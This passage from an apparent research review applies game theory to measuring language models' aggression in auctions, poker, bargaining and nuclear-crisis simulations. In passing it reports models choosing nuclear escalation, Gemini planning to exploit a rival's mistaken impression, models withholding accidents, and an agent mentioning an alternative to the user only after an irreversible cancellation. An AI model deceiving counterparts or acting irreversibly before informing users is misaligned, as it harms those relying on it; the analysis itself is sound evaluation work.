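The amount a player has already bid doesn't affect whether another bid is worthwhile. With a $20 prize, bidding again pays whenever the rival has more than a 5% chance of quitting, whether the player has bid $2 or $50 so far. Two players can therefore make a sensible choice at every turn and still lose far more than the prize is worth. If each player has a 5% chance of quitting at each turn, both bids pass $20 in about 13% of auctions.

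Escalation isn't inevitable, though. *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2009) shows that the auction has equilibria in which one player always continues and the other always stops, so a player known never to quit gets the prize cheaply. *Bubbles are rational* (2013) adds that it is not an equilibrium for nobody to bid, because a single bid would then win. It also quotes Shubik as saying that nothing special happens if the auction has an upper limit. Experiments that tell models exactly when a game will end may therefore miss this kind of escalation.

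The biologist John Maynard Smith analysed a similar contest, the war of attrition, in 1974. Two animals display at each other until one gives up, and the longer they display, the more both lose. In the equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, the chance that an animal is willing to lose more than x for a prize worth V is e^(−x/V). On average each loses V/2 by displaying, so their combined losses equal the value of the prize. In about 14% of contests, each animal's loss from displaying is greater than V.

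Neither game requires players to care about what they have already spent, but players who do care may go on even longer. In *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (2021), a biased player feels that quitting costs a share λ of past spending, and continues if the expected payoff from doing so exceeds −λ times that spending. In the $20 auction, a player with a λ of 5% who has already bid $20 would bid again for any chance of winning, however small.

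A model that rarely plays Hawk can still escalate a long way when the steps are small. With a prize of 4 and an injury of 10, yielding is better than fighting against a rival who fights more than 40% of the time. In the $20 auction, the next step costs so little that continuing is worthwhile even if the rival stays in 94% of the time. A model that maximizes its expected payoff could therefore yield in the first game and keep bidding in the second.

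### Language models in auctions and waiting games

The only language-model dollar auction with published results seems to be a hackathon project from October 2023. In *Exploring multi-agent interactions in the dollar auction*, Broadley and Huang ran 50 auctions in which two copies of GPT-3.5 bid in five-cent steps and talked between bids. Twenty auctions never finished, mostly because the agents kept talking without deciding to bid. The first player won 21 of the other 30. Bids rarely went above a dollar.

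Broadley and Huang read 11 of the conversations and found that the agents tried six times to cooperate by splitting the winnings and succeeded twice. The instructions also made a difference. Under an earlier prompt that asked the agents to calculate their gains and losses, three of four games never started because one agent declined to bid.

In an informal test against a human opponent, ChatGPT bid up to a dollar, stopped and lost the dollar. It then agreed to play again and did the same thing. The reasoning that justified its earlier bids applied just as well at a dollar. The model may have treated the value of the prize, an obvious place to stop, as a limit, much as Kahn's thresholds might hold back two countries. If so, how far a model escalates may depend on how clearly such thresholds are marked.

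It is still unclear whether models bid more cautiously than people. Broadley and Huang had no human players of their own. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that no published study compares language models with people in all-pay auctions, where losers pay as well as winners. Affonso's 38 games include an all-pay auction, but in the standard form each bidder names one amount instead of raising it in steps. His 25 models also had similar competitiveness scores (0.28 to 0.38), so the index would be of little use for ranking them.

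*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) found that agents in the war of attrition tended to end the game early even without extra training, though they lasted longer in a version with an evolving environment. Ending early isn't necessarily timid, since leaving at once is the best reply to a rival who will never quit.

Centipede games also proceed in steps, but continuing is the cooperative choice. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on a six-turn game with a pot that starts at 40 units and grows by 40 after each pass. At each turn, one player can pass or end the game by taking 75% of the pot and leaving the other player 25%. The taker gets 30 units and the other player 10 at the first turn, but 180 and 60 at the sixth. Even so, each player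 does better by taking now than by letting the other take next (30 instead of 20 at the first turn), so in theory the game should end immediately.

GPT-5.1 always passed when the game would end in an equal split. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, took the money from the third turn onward. A model that simply tended to keep going would look generous in this game and reckless in a dollar auction, so testers can't treat persistence as aggression.

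The study also provides little evidence about how a model changes as a game unfolds, because Saponara and colleagues asked for a choice at each turn separately, without having the models play the earlier turns. Three of the eight models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, passed a test of the rules less than 23% of the time, so some of their choices may reflect confusion.

### Do models throw good money after bad?

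Models deciding alone don't seem to have much sunk-cost bias. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted a classic business experiment for OpenAI's o4-mini. The model put $10 million into one of two company divisions, learned how that division had done, and then split another $20 million between the two.

After poor results, o4-mini gave the original division $4.65 million on average, compared with $14.41 million after good results. It gave a failing division slightly more, $5.18 million, when a predecessor had made the first investment. People in the original experiment instead invested most in a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. In 500 trials as an adviser, o4-mini never supported putting more money into a failing division.

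Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, likewise found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B in either textbook or invented scenarios. He puts the effect in people at about 35 percentage points. He also cites an earlier study of eight models in which the effect was weak or negligible.

The escalation rate changed when Barkett and colleagues had two agents discuss the investment. The agents escalated in 99.2% of trials as equals, and in 46.2% when one decided and the other only advised. Several agents jointly advising one country in a crisis simulation could therefore escalate more than the same model would alone.

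Escalation was also common when the prompt cast o4-mini as an executive who had championed the failing division for over 20 years. On average, it gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget. But this isn't clearly a bias, because the prompt also tied the executive's stock options to the division, which gave the character a reason to support it. Similarly, a leader in Payne's simulation has a reason to escalate when told in the briefing that allies will desert a country that backs down.

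None of these experiments included a rival who could quit. The dollar auction shows that a model without sunk-cost bias may still keep escalating if it thinks the other side is about to quit.

### A small Hawk rate over many turns

Even a model that rarely chooses the aggressive option may choose it at some point in a long crisis. If it does so in 10% of independent choices, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 turns is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The same calculation for other rates gives:

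| Hawk rate per choice | Chance of at least one Hawk choice in 20 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 30% | 99.9% |

Small differences between peaceful models can therefore matter. Telling rates of 1% and 5% apart reliably in a matrix game takes about 280 independent choices from each model. Over 20 turns, though, those rates become an 18% and a 64% chance of fighting at least once. Differences between aggressive models shrink, because models with rates of 10% and 30% are both very likely to fight at some point.

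The same calculation can turn a per-game rate into a per-turn rate. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and Claude made a strategic threat or went further in 64% of them. If turns were independent, a rate of about 6% per turn would produce that figure. Gemini's figure was 29%, which would take about 2% per turn. These rates are similar to the low risk-taking scores of most of the models Affonso tested, so a model could nearly always swerve in Chicken and still threaten nuclear war in most of its games.

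But real turns aren't independent. A 10% Hawk rate could come from a model that always fights in one of ten kinds of scenario and never in the others. Its chance of fighting during a 20-turn crisis would then be 10%, not 88%. In Chupilkin's attack game, nearly all the wars began in the first period, whereas independent choices would have spread them out much more.

Dependence can also make a crisis more dangerous than the formula suggests. A model may become more likely to fight as it loses ground or after its rival attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 99–100% of first rounds in Affonso's cooperation games but in only 56.9% of tenth rounds. Part of that drop may have occurred because the tenth round was known to be the last, but a tester who saw only opening moves would have missed the drop entirely.

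### Where does Hawk begin?

To compare a ladder with a Hawk rate, a tester has to decide which rungs count as Hawk. The simplest way is to pick a cut-off and count how often each model reaches it, but the ranking of Payne's three models depends on the cut-off. Claude is the most aggressive if Hawk begins at "strategic threat" and the least aggressive if it begins at "strategic war". The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.5.

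The choice of cut-off can change which of two models looks more aggressive when one often climbs partway and the other rarely climbs but sometimes goes to the top. Suppose model A climbs to rung 5 of a ten-rung ladder in every game, while model B stays on rung 1 in nine games out of ten and climbs to rung 10 in the other. Model A looks more aggressive if the cut-off is between rungs 2 and 5, but model B does if it is higher. One model is unambiguously more aggressive only if it reaches every rung at least as often as the other, and some rungs more often.

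Payne's results cover too few games to firmly establish the reversal. Claude reached a strategic threat nine times and never went on to all-out war. The other two models together also reached that level nine times and went on to all-out war three times, twice by accident. Even if the accidents are counted as choices, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in five.

Low cut-offs also fail to separate the models, because all three reached nuclear signalling in at least 93% of their games. Very high cut-offs leave hardly any events to count. All-out war is probably the closest match to Hawk in Chicken, since both sides suffer their worst outcome at that level, but only three of the 42 results reached it. Strategic threats are frequent enough to compare, but making a threat isn't the same as fighting.

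A tester should therefore fix the cut-off before seeing the results, and report how often each model reached every rung. With only three models, a tester who tried several cut-offs afterwards could easily find one at which the Hawk rate seemed, by luck, to predict escalation.

### Answering the other side's last step

In a long crisis, how a model responds to its rival may matter more than how aggressively it opens. Suppose two models each respond to the other's last action with one that is 1.1 times as high on Payne's scale. If both start at 50, they reach about 340 after 20 turns. Two models that start twice as high, at 100, but respond at 0.9 times the rival's level fall to about 12 over the same period.

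A two-action game can measure whether a model retaliates, but it can't measure this multiplier, because the only possible replies are Hawk and Dove. Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated and after it had defected. If those two rates are a and b, the long-run cooperation rate between two copies of a model that each react only to the other's last move is b/(1 − a + b). The last column below gives this estimate.

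| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Long-run rate against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 1% |

Llama comes second despite cooperating rarely, because it is more likely to cooperate after a defection than after cooperation. GPT-4.1 usually returns cooperation, but it so rarely cooperates after a defection that a single one could start a very long conflict. Real games would differ from these estimates, since models also react to their own past moves and to the number of rounds left. Even so, by these estimates, two models that both start peacefully could have very different outcomes.

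These rates come from cooperation games, and a model that retaliates there may not do so in Chicken, where answering Hawk with Hawk gives both players their worst outcome. Researchers could use Affonso's published data to calculate how often a model in Chicken plays Hawk after its opponent has played Hawk. That rate would probably predict escalation better than the model's overall Hawk rate.

Some escalation is sudden, though. Gemini reached all-out war by the fourth turn of one of Payne's games, and GPT-5.2 once went from a conventional operation to a nuclear campaign in a single turn. Neither sunk costs nor a steady multiplier would explain these jumps. Researchers could use Payne's full results, which are online, to estimate how strongly each model responds to its rival's last action and how often it skips most of the escalation ladder.

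## What changes when the opponent's strength is unknown?

In the standard Hawk-Dove game, both players are equally strong and know it, so each has an even chance of winning a fight. Real rivals are rarely equal, and each usually has to guess the other's strength. A model may attack because it underestimates its rival rather than because it prefers to fight, and its Hawk rate would look the same in both cases.

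### When both sides know who is stronger

The biologist Geoffrey Parker argued in 1974 that animals should assess a rival's fighting ability, which depends on things like size and weapons, before deciding whether to fight. Two years later, Maynard Smith and Parker added unequal strength to the Hawk-Dove game. If the larger animal wins a fight with probability x, the payoffs when both fight are:

- Larger animal: xV − (1 − x)C
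- Smaller animal: (1 − x)V − xC

If the prize is 10, the penalty for losing is 12 and the larger animal wins with probability x = 0.8, fighting gives the larger animal an average of 5.6 and the smaller one −7.6. The smaller animal does better by retreating, which gives it 0, so the larger one takes the prize without a fight. Both should fight only if the penalty for losing is less than 2.5.

As with the rule about who came first, a Hawk rate would then mostly measure how often a player was the stronger side.

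Known inequality prevents fights here because the weaker side can retreat without penalty and leave the prize intact. Inequality had the opposite effect in Borah's resource games with kings and bosses. Across 11 models, giving one agent more power cut survival by up to 87.3% and total payoffs by up to 73.5%. A king could empty the pool without risking injury, and the weaker agents could not retreat safely.

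### How likely must a strong rival be before attacking stops paying?

Now suppose a player can't tell whether its rival is weak or strong. The prize is still 10 and losing still costs 12. The player wins 80% of fights against a weak rival and 30% against a strong one, so fighting is worth:

- Against a weak rival: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6
- Against a strong rival: 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 12 = −5.4

If the rival is strong with probability q and is certain to fight, fighting is worth 5.6 − 11q on average. Yielding is worth 0, so fighting is better if q is below about 0.51.

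Two models could both attack in this situation for different reasons. Model A has no preference for fighting itself, but it estimates q at 0.4, which gives attacking an expected payoff of 1.2. Model B estimates q at 0.6, which gives an expected payoff of -1, but it also has a preference for fighting equivalent to 5 extra points. Both have a Hawk rate of 100%. If a reliable report then shows that q is 0.9, the expected payoff falls to -4.3 for both models. Model A yields, while model B still attacks because the extra 5 points bring its total to 0.7.

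A tester could tell the two models apart by stating q in the prompt and raising it until each one stops attacking. Model A would stop at 0.51 and model B at about 0.96. The prompt would also have to say that the rival will fight, because otherwise a model that places no value on fighting itself but assigns a 50% chance to its rival yielding would also stop at about 0.96.

This test works only if a model acts on what it believes. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) argues that models' beliefs often don't follow from their observations, and their actions often don't follow from their beliefs. In some of its experiments, a model plays a matrix game repeatedly against a fixed opponent and has to work out from past moves which type of opponent it faces. A model could identify the type correctly and still fail to use that information when choosing its move.

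### Fights caused by bad estimates

Maynard Smith and Parker also modeled what happens when animals misjudge each other's size. Half the animals are large and half are small, and a large one always beats a small one. Each animal judges whether its rival is smaller, equal or larger, and in their main example it is wrong a third of the time. For a wide range of costs, the stable strategy is to fight a rival that looks smaller and back off from one that looks larger.

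With a prize of 10 and a cost of 12, the formula predicts that an animal fights 73% of the time when its rival looks equal in size. A large animal facing a small one fights 91% of the time, and the small one fights 24% of the time. Both follow the same strategy, but an observer counting Hawk choices would think the large one was nearly four times as aggressive. They fight each other in about 22% of such meetings, compared with none if they could judge size perfectly.

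Real animals seem to follow conditional strategies of this kind. *Dung fly struggles* reports that males competing for a female respond to their size relative to the rival's, not just their own size. Attackers gave up sooner the larger the defending male was relative to them.

### Learning a rival's strength by fighting

A fight can itself reveal who is stronger. Maynard Smith and Parker imagined two rams that butt heads for up to five rounds over a prize worth 10. Losing the rounds costs 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in turn. The rams know how often the stronger of the two wins a round, but not which of them it is. The stable strategy depends on how much each round reveals:

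| Chance that the stronger ram wins a round | When a ram retreats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 28% retreat if they lose round 1, 72% if they lose round 4 |
| 60% | 14% if they lose round 1, 17% round 2, 69% round 4 |
| 70–80% | If it loses round 3 |
| 85–90% | If it loses round 2 |
| 95–100% | If it loses round 1 |

One loss is enough to make a ram leave when the stronger ram nearly always wins. If the rams are evenly matched, a ram learns nothing from a loss, and most go on to the fourth round. A ram that lost all four rounds would have given up 15 for a chance at a prize worth 10.

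Enquist and Leimar developed this idea in 1983 into the sequential assessment game, in which each exchange improves both animals' estimates of their relative strength, and one leaves once it is sufficiently sure that it is weaker. The game's main predictions, as listed in the lecture notes *Sequential assessment*, are that fights last longer and do more harm when the rivals are closely matched. *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1981) concludes that contests should be short when the harm from fighting is large relative to the value of the prize.

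A limited attack in a crisis simulation could therefore be a way to test a rival, like the rams' first round. A model that probed and then withdrew would look aggressive if a tester counted its opening moves, but restrained if the tester measured how far it eventually escalated. A one-round Hawk-Dove game doesn't allow such a test, because a player can learn about the rival's strength only by risking the full injury.

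### Why countries fight instead of comparing notes

Fearon, the political scientist who analysed costly signals, also asked why countries fight when they could agree on the likely result in advance and avoid the losses. In his example, two countries are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. On average, war leaves each with 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

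*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows that this range can disappear if the countries disagree about who would win. If both are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Fearon argues that rational leaders can disagree like this only if they have private information, such as secret war plans. Leaders could share this information, but a country that admits weakness will get a worse deal, and one that reveals its plans may lose its advantage.

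His main example of a disagreement about strength is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. With the stakes of the $100 example, Russia would have valued war at nearly $80 and Japan at $30, so no split of the $100 would have been acceptable to both. The Japanese knew more about both armies, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe them if they had said so.

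War can also start when countries agree about their strength but one doesn't know how much war would cost the other. Suppose country A, with the same even odds and $20 cost, makes a final demand to country B. B will accept $40 or more if war would cost it $10, and $10 or more if war would cost it $40. A can demand $60, which B would accept in either case, or it can demand $90 and fight if war would cost B only $10.

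If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is tough, the larger demand is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = $66 on average, more than the $60 from the safe demand. A therefore accepts a 40% risk of war without wanting one. If A thought the chance of a tough B was above 50%, it would make the safe demand. Two models with identical aims could behave very differently in this game because their estimates differ slightly.

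Fearon's theory explains why wars are possible better than it explains any particular war. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads. If he is right, even an excellent measure of aggression could predict only how often a model fights over many crises.

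Hidden strength also gives a player a reason to fight when the immediate prize isn't worth it. In the chain-store game, which the economist Reinhard Selten described in 1978, a shop with branches in many towns can fight each new competitor at a loss. If competitors suspect that the shop might enjoy fighting, an ordinary shop gains by fighting early ones to scare off the rest. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026) adds a flow of news about the shop's type and finds that this news weakens the motive to fight, because it erodes any reputation the shop builds. A model might similarly play Hawk in the early rounds of a repeated game to look tough, then stop when there are no later opponents to deter.

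### How well do models forecast their rivals?

In Payne's nuclear crises, the models mainly had to guess each other's resolve. They cited figures for both sides' nuclear strength in their written reasoning, so they knew that part of the balance. In the no-deadline games that GPT-5.2 lost by showing restraint, it had the larger nuclear force, 57% to 43%.

Payne measured the average gap between a model's forecasts and its rival's actions, in points on his escalation scale. In the bias column below, a positive number means that the model tended to underestimate its rivals:

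| Model | Average error | Bias | Average miss when too low | Forecasts that were too low (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 172 | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 135 | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 179 | 26% |

The last column can be calculated from the others if they all cover the same turns. Half the sum of the error and the bias is the error from underestimates. For GPT-5.2, this is (97 + 43)/2 = 70, and 70/135 is about 52%. GPT-5.2's underestimates were smaller than the other two models' but about twice as frequent.

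Claude's lower average error doesn't necessarily make it the best judge of opponents, because the models didn't face the same ones. Claude forecast GPT-5.2, which usually did what it announced in games without a deadline, while GPT-5.2 forecast Claude, which often went further than it had announced. The steps on the scale are also uneven. An error of 85 points is larger than the gap between returning to pre-crisis positions (0) and a major conventional operation (80), but smaller than the gap between the two highest kinds of nuclear threat (850 and 950).

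Of the models, GPT-5.2 most underestimated how far its rivals would escalate, yet it was also the most restrained in games without a deadline. Its median highest action was 175, compared with about 850 for Claude. In the example with weak and strong rivals, underestimating a rival makes attacking more attractive, so we would expect the opposite. This may be because the rules differ. Payne's simulation rewards outbidding, so a model that expects a mild action can reply mildly, whereas in Hawk-Dove a model that expects its rival to yield should fight. The same error about a rival could therefore lower a model's escalation score and raise its Hawk rate.

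GPT-5.2's rivals made the opposite mistake by taking its restraint for weakness. In one game, Claude was close to total victory with two turns left. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat and not followed through, which Claude took as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. Claude predicted that GPT-5.2 would carry out a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 made a strategic nuclear threat and won.

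Another of Payne's examples is less convincing. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a nuclear threat. Payne's note says that GPT-5.2 then chose all-out nuclear war. In fact, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, and one of its two accidents turned this into all-out war. Gemini's forecast was therefore close to what GPT-5.2 intended.

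Accidents also gave one side private information, and the models sometimes tried to use it to their advantage. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its rival now overestimated its willingness to take risks, and planned to exploit that impression. Fearon describes this incentive to mislead. A rival that overestimates a model's aggression can also escalate in response.

### Experiments that hide strength or resources

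Some newer experiments hide more of the rival's position. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 reasoning models fought one-on-one matches on a small grid, each trying to destroy the other's base. Neither side could see the whole map or the other's stock of uranium. The models constantly exchanged messages, ceasefire offers and ultimatums but almost never reached an agreement.

About 58% of the illegal moves the models attempted came from mistakes about hidden parts of the map or the current state of the game. A model may therefore order an attack that looks reckless because it has lost track of where things are. The benchmark isn't a good test of willingness to fight because the only way to win is to destroy the enemy, and it included only 54 matches, or about seven per model.

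*WARBENCH* (2026) removed information from 136 military scenarios. The quality of the models' decisions stayed fairly stable at first, then collapsed as more details were removed. Contradictory intelligence also caused severe drops in every model. The models relied on the simplest figures available rather than becoming more cautious. The benchmark scores the quality of decisions, so a lower score could mean a needless attack or a needless retreat. Still, the results suggest that a Hawk rate measured with complete information may not apply when information is missing.

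Poker gives a clearer view of aggression under uncertainty, because each player knows its own cards but not its rival's. *Game Arena* (2026) recorded how often ten models opened the betting with a raise when they acted first in two-player games. Results are in big blinds, a standard forced bet, per 100 hands:

| Model | Hands opened with a raise | Result per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98.3% | −94.9 |
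| Grok 4 | 95.0% | +27.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.7% | +46.6 |

GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 raise at similar rates but had the worst and best results, respectively. A model that raises with 98% of its hands is hardly using its private information at this stage, since it raises with weak hands almost as often as with strong ones. The raise rate alone can't show whether a model chooses well when to raise, so a tester would have to compare how often it raises with strong and weak hands.

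*Poker Arena* (2026) measured aggression in two ways, and a different model ranked highest on each. GPT entered the most hands (32.0%), but once in a hand, Grok made the most bets and raises per call (3.34, compared with 0.69 for Kimi). Claude finished with the most chips, and Grok came second.

Google's models were the most selective in both poker studies. Gemini entered only 14.8% of hands in *Poker Arena*, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the lowest opening rate in *Game Arena*, at 52.8%. Yet Gemini 3 Flash was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in Payne's simulation. The model versions and settings differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat caution with a weak hand as a sign of general restraint.

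Bargaining experiments can control more precisely what each side knows about the other. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a seller knows its own cost and a buyer knows its own value. They take turns making offers, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. In one condition, one side gets full information and the other gets the least. A tester could use the same design to see whether a model demands more because it knows the other side is weak or demands a lot regardless of what it knows.

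Two sides can fail to reach a deal that would benefit both without either being stubborn. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that even the strongest agents missed some of the possible gains from trade. It cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 theorem that no set of rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy when both sides have private values and can walk away.

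A tester therefore needs to know what a sensible player with the same information would do. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) calculates this benchmark for a supply-chain negotiation in which one side privately knows whether it is a high or low type. When the buyer makes the first offer, the low type can offer terms that the high type would gain nothing by copying, so the offer reveals its type. Both types should then reach a deal in the first round, and a model that keeps haggling after that round departs from the benchmark.

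## What changes when a move cannot be undone or time runs out?

In a Hawk-Dove game, disaster is a lost fight, which subtracts C from a player's payoff. The player averages that loss with the other possible outcomes, so some risk of a fight is worth taking however large C is. With a prize of 4 and a C of 1,000, Hawk has the higher expected payoff as long as the rival plays Hawk less than 0.4% of the time. In a crisis, by contrast, some moves end the game, and no later gain can offset them.

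Playing the game repeatedly doesn't fix this. In Affonso's ten-round Chicken, a model that crashes in round three simply goes on to round four. Suppose instead that a fight between two Hawks ended the series, and let W be what a player expects to earn in the remaining rounds. Hawk is then better than Dove only if the rival's chance of playing Hawk, p, satisfies:

p < V/(C + 2W)

W counts twice as much as C because when two Hawks meet, each loses C only half the time but always loses W. If the prize is 4, C is 10 and 12 more peaceful rounds are worth 2 each, then W is 24 and the threshold falls from 40% to about 7%. In the last round W is 0, so the threshold returns to 40%. A one-round game is a last round, so its Hawk rate measures how a model plays when it has no later rounds to lose.

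Existing simulations don't test this well either, because a final move often helps the player who makes it. In Touchent's game, launching wins at no risk. In Ricci's matches, where destroying the enemy was the only way to win, models launched 46 game-ending bombs. In Payne's nuclear crises, the outcome counts as mutual destruction only if both sides choose all-out war on the same turn. These games mostly show whether a model will do something irreversible to a rival, not whether it will risk an irreversible disaster for itself.

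### The value of waiting

A move can be very expensive and still be reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper about software agents, defines an action as reversible if another action can restore the original state, and as irreversible if nothing can or the cost of doing so is prohibitive. Sanctions may cost billions, but a government can lift them, whereas an artillery strike that costs very little can cause deaths that cannot be undone.

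The first use of a nuclear weapon by either side is an irreversible threshold in Payne's simulation. Until then, a strategic nuclear threat gains only as much territory as a milder nuclear threat. Afterward, strategic threats count in full for the rest of the game, even if both sides later show restraint.

When a decision is final and its results are uncertain, there is a value in keeping the choice open. *Metis AI* (2026) traces this idea to the economists Arrow and Fisher, who called it quasi-option value in 1974. Suppose a country thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is about to attack. Compared with never striking, striking first is worth 10 if the country is right and −10 if it is wrong. Its options are:

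- Strike now: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Wait a turn at a cost of 1, learn the truth, and strike only if necessary: 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5

Striking now looks better than doing nothing, but waiting is better still. If the country could undo a mistaken strike without loss, striking now would be worth 6 and the country would have no reason to wait. Waiting also stops being worthwhile if the delay itself reduces the payoff by more than 4, or if no turns are left.

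Claude chose to wait in Payne's first-strike scenario, even though the briefing made waiting look disastrous. A one-round Hawk-Dove game has no option to wait, so it can't show whether a model would hold off for better information.

Some models seem to be more careful when an action is irreversible. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents whose tools might have shown them only part of the relevant information. When 13 of them repeated the test with a reversible action, four went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often in one version, and three did so 29 to 38 points more often in another. The others apparently changed less, so two models could be equally willing to act in general but differ in how much irreversibility deters them. Models can also raise a concern too late. In one version, when Qwen3.5-27B went ahead with an irreversible cancellation, it told the user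 about another possible match only afterwards in 63% of those runs.

### Accidents

A crisis can also end in disaster without anyone choosing it. If each turn carries a 2% chance of unintended escalation, the chance of at least one accident in 30 turns is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. If each of two countries has its own 2% risk, the figure rises to about 70%. Accidental escalation can't happen in the standard matrix game, because a model that chooses Dove always plays Dove.

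Accidents are much more common in Payne's simulation. Any action from nuclear signalling upward has a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of rising by one to three rungs, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. There were 46 accidents across the 21 games, roughly one for every six nuclear-level actions. The side Payne designated as the aggressor had 34 of them, which he says is because it took more nuclear-level actions.

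Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars, while Gemini chose its one deliberately. In one game, though, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which is one rung below all-out war. Any accident at that level starts an all-out war, so the choice carried a 5–15% risk of one. Schelling described threats of this kind, in which a country deliberately accepts some chance of losing control, as leaving something to chance.

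Claude's clean record is partly luck. By Payne's count, it reached a strategic nuclear threat (850) ten times, and an accident of two or three rungs would have turned any of these threats into all-out war. If all three sizes of accident are equally likely, the chance of avoiding all-out war all ten times is about 71% at the lowest accident rate and 35% at the highest. A fairer measure of recklessness would count the risk of each choice a model makes, as well as the outcome.

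None of the models told a rival that an escalation had been an accident, even though the simulation privately notified them of the accident and prompted them to consider disclosing it. Payne argues that models also misread their rivals' accidents as deliberate, as people often do. But most nuclear-level actions were deliberate, so a rival that assumed intent would usually have been right. An admission would also have proved little, since a deliberate attacker could say the same thing.

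### Harsher fights and less time to think

Even people may not respond much to the size of C, the cost of losing a fight. In *Is hostile behavior intuitive or deliberative?*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2026) had 1,120 British adults play one round of Hawk-Dove online for real money. Each person started with 160 points, worth 80p, and competed for a prize of 120 points. C ranged from 136 to 440 points, so two Hawks ended up with 152 points each at the lowest cost and nothing at the highest. Each person saw only one of the seven costs, and the choices were labelled A and B.

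There were also four time conditions, with 280 people in each. One group could take as long as it liked, a second had ten seconds, a third had to wait at least 60 seconds, and a fourth had to use that wait to write a reason for its choice. Bilancini and colleagues chart the Hawk rates for each cost without printing the numbers, but their regressions give these estimates:

| Cost of losing | Equilibrium Hawk rate | Estimated rate, no enforced wait | Estimated rate, 60-second wait |
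|---|---|---|---|
| 136 | 88% | 36% | 31% |
| 160 | 75% | 36% | 28% |
| 200 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| 240 | 50% | 35% | 22% |
| 280 | 43% | 35% | 20% |
| 360 | 33% | 35% | 18% |
| 440 | 27% | 35% | 17% |

People who didn't have to wait played Hawk about as often when the loss from a fight was ruinous as when it was mild. Those who had to wait played Hawk less often as the loss grew. Bilancini and colleagues suggest that responding to payoffs may require deliberation. The evidence for this is weak, because if waiting had no effect, a difference this large in how the two groups responded to the loss would still occur about 8% of the time. Seeing losses of several sizes might also have made people more sensitive to them.

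The time conditions had a clearer effect. The Hawk rate was 31% with no time limit, 40% with a ten-second limit, 24% when players had to wait, and 22% when they had to wait and write a reason. But the increase under time pressure came mostly from 50 people who missed the limit. The published regressions imply that about two thirds of them played Hawk, compared with about 35% of those who answered in time. Bilancini and colleagues argue that these people felt the pressure most. However, the late responders also chose on a second screen, with a message to hurry and their extra time shown in a red box, so the warning itself may have affected them.

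More deliberation may not make a language model more peaceful. People who had to write down their reasons were less hostile than the untimed group, but Claude Sonnet launched more often in Touchent's game when told to write out its analysis in English. A time limit in seconds may also have little effect on a model. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) found that negotiating agents coped well with a limit on the number of turns but poorly with a real-time limit. Reminding them on every turn that a deadline was approaching led to more deals than giving them a numerical countdown. Time pressure can therefore make models reach agreement faster, as well as make them fight, if the game allows a deal.

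### Deadlines in the nuclear crises

Deadlines transformed one of Payne's three models. GPT-5.2's median highest action rose from 175, nuclear posturing, in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline, while Claude's stayed near 850. The table shows each model's average action and its wins against the other models:

| Model | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline |
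|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's average action was clearly the least aggressive of any model's without a deadline and narrowly the most aggressive with one, so a single Hawk rate couldn't predict both rankings.

GPT-5.2 reached the level Payne classes as tactical nuclear use in one of its six open-ended results and all eight of its deadline results. Despite the small number of games, this difference is too large to dismiss as noise. If deadlines had no effect, a split this extreme would occur only about 0.3% of the time. This calculation treats the results as independent, although two of the six open-ended results come from one game GPT-5.2 played against itself.

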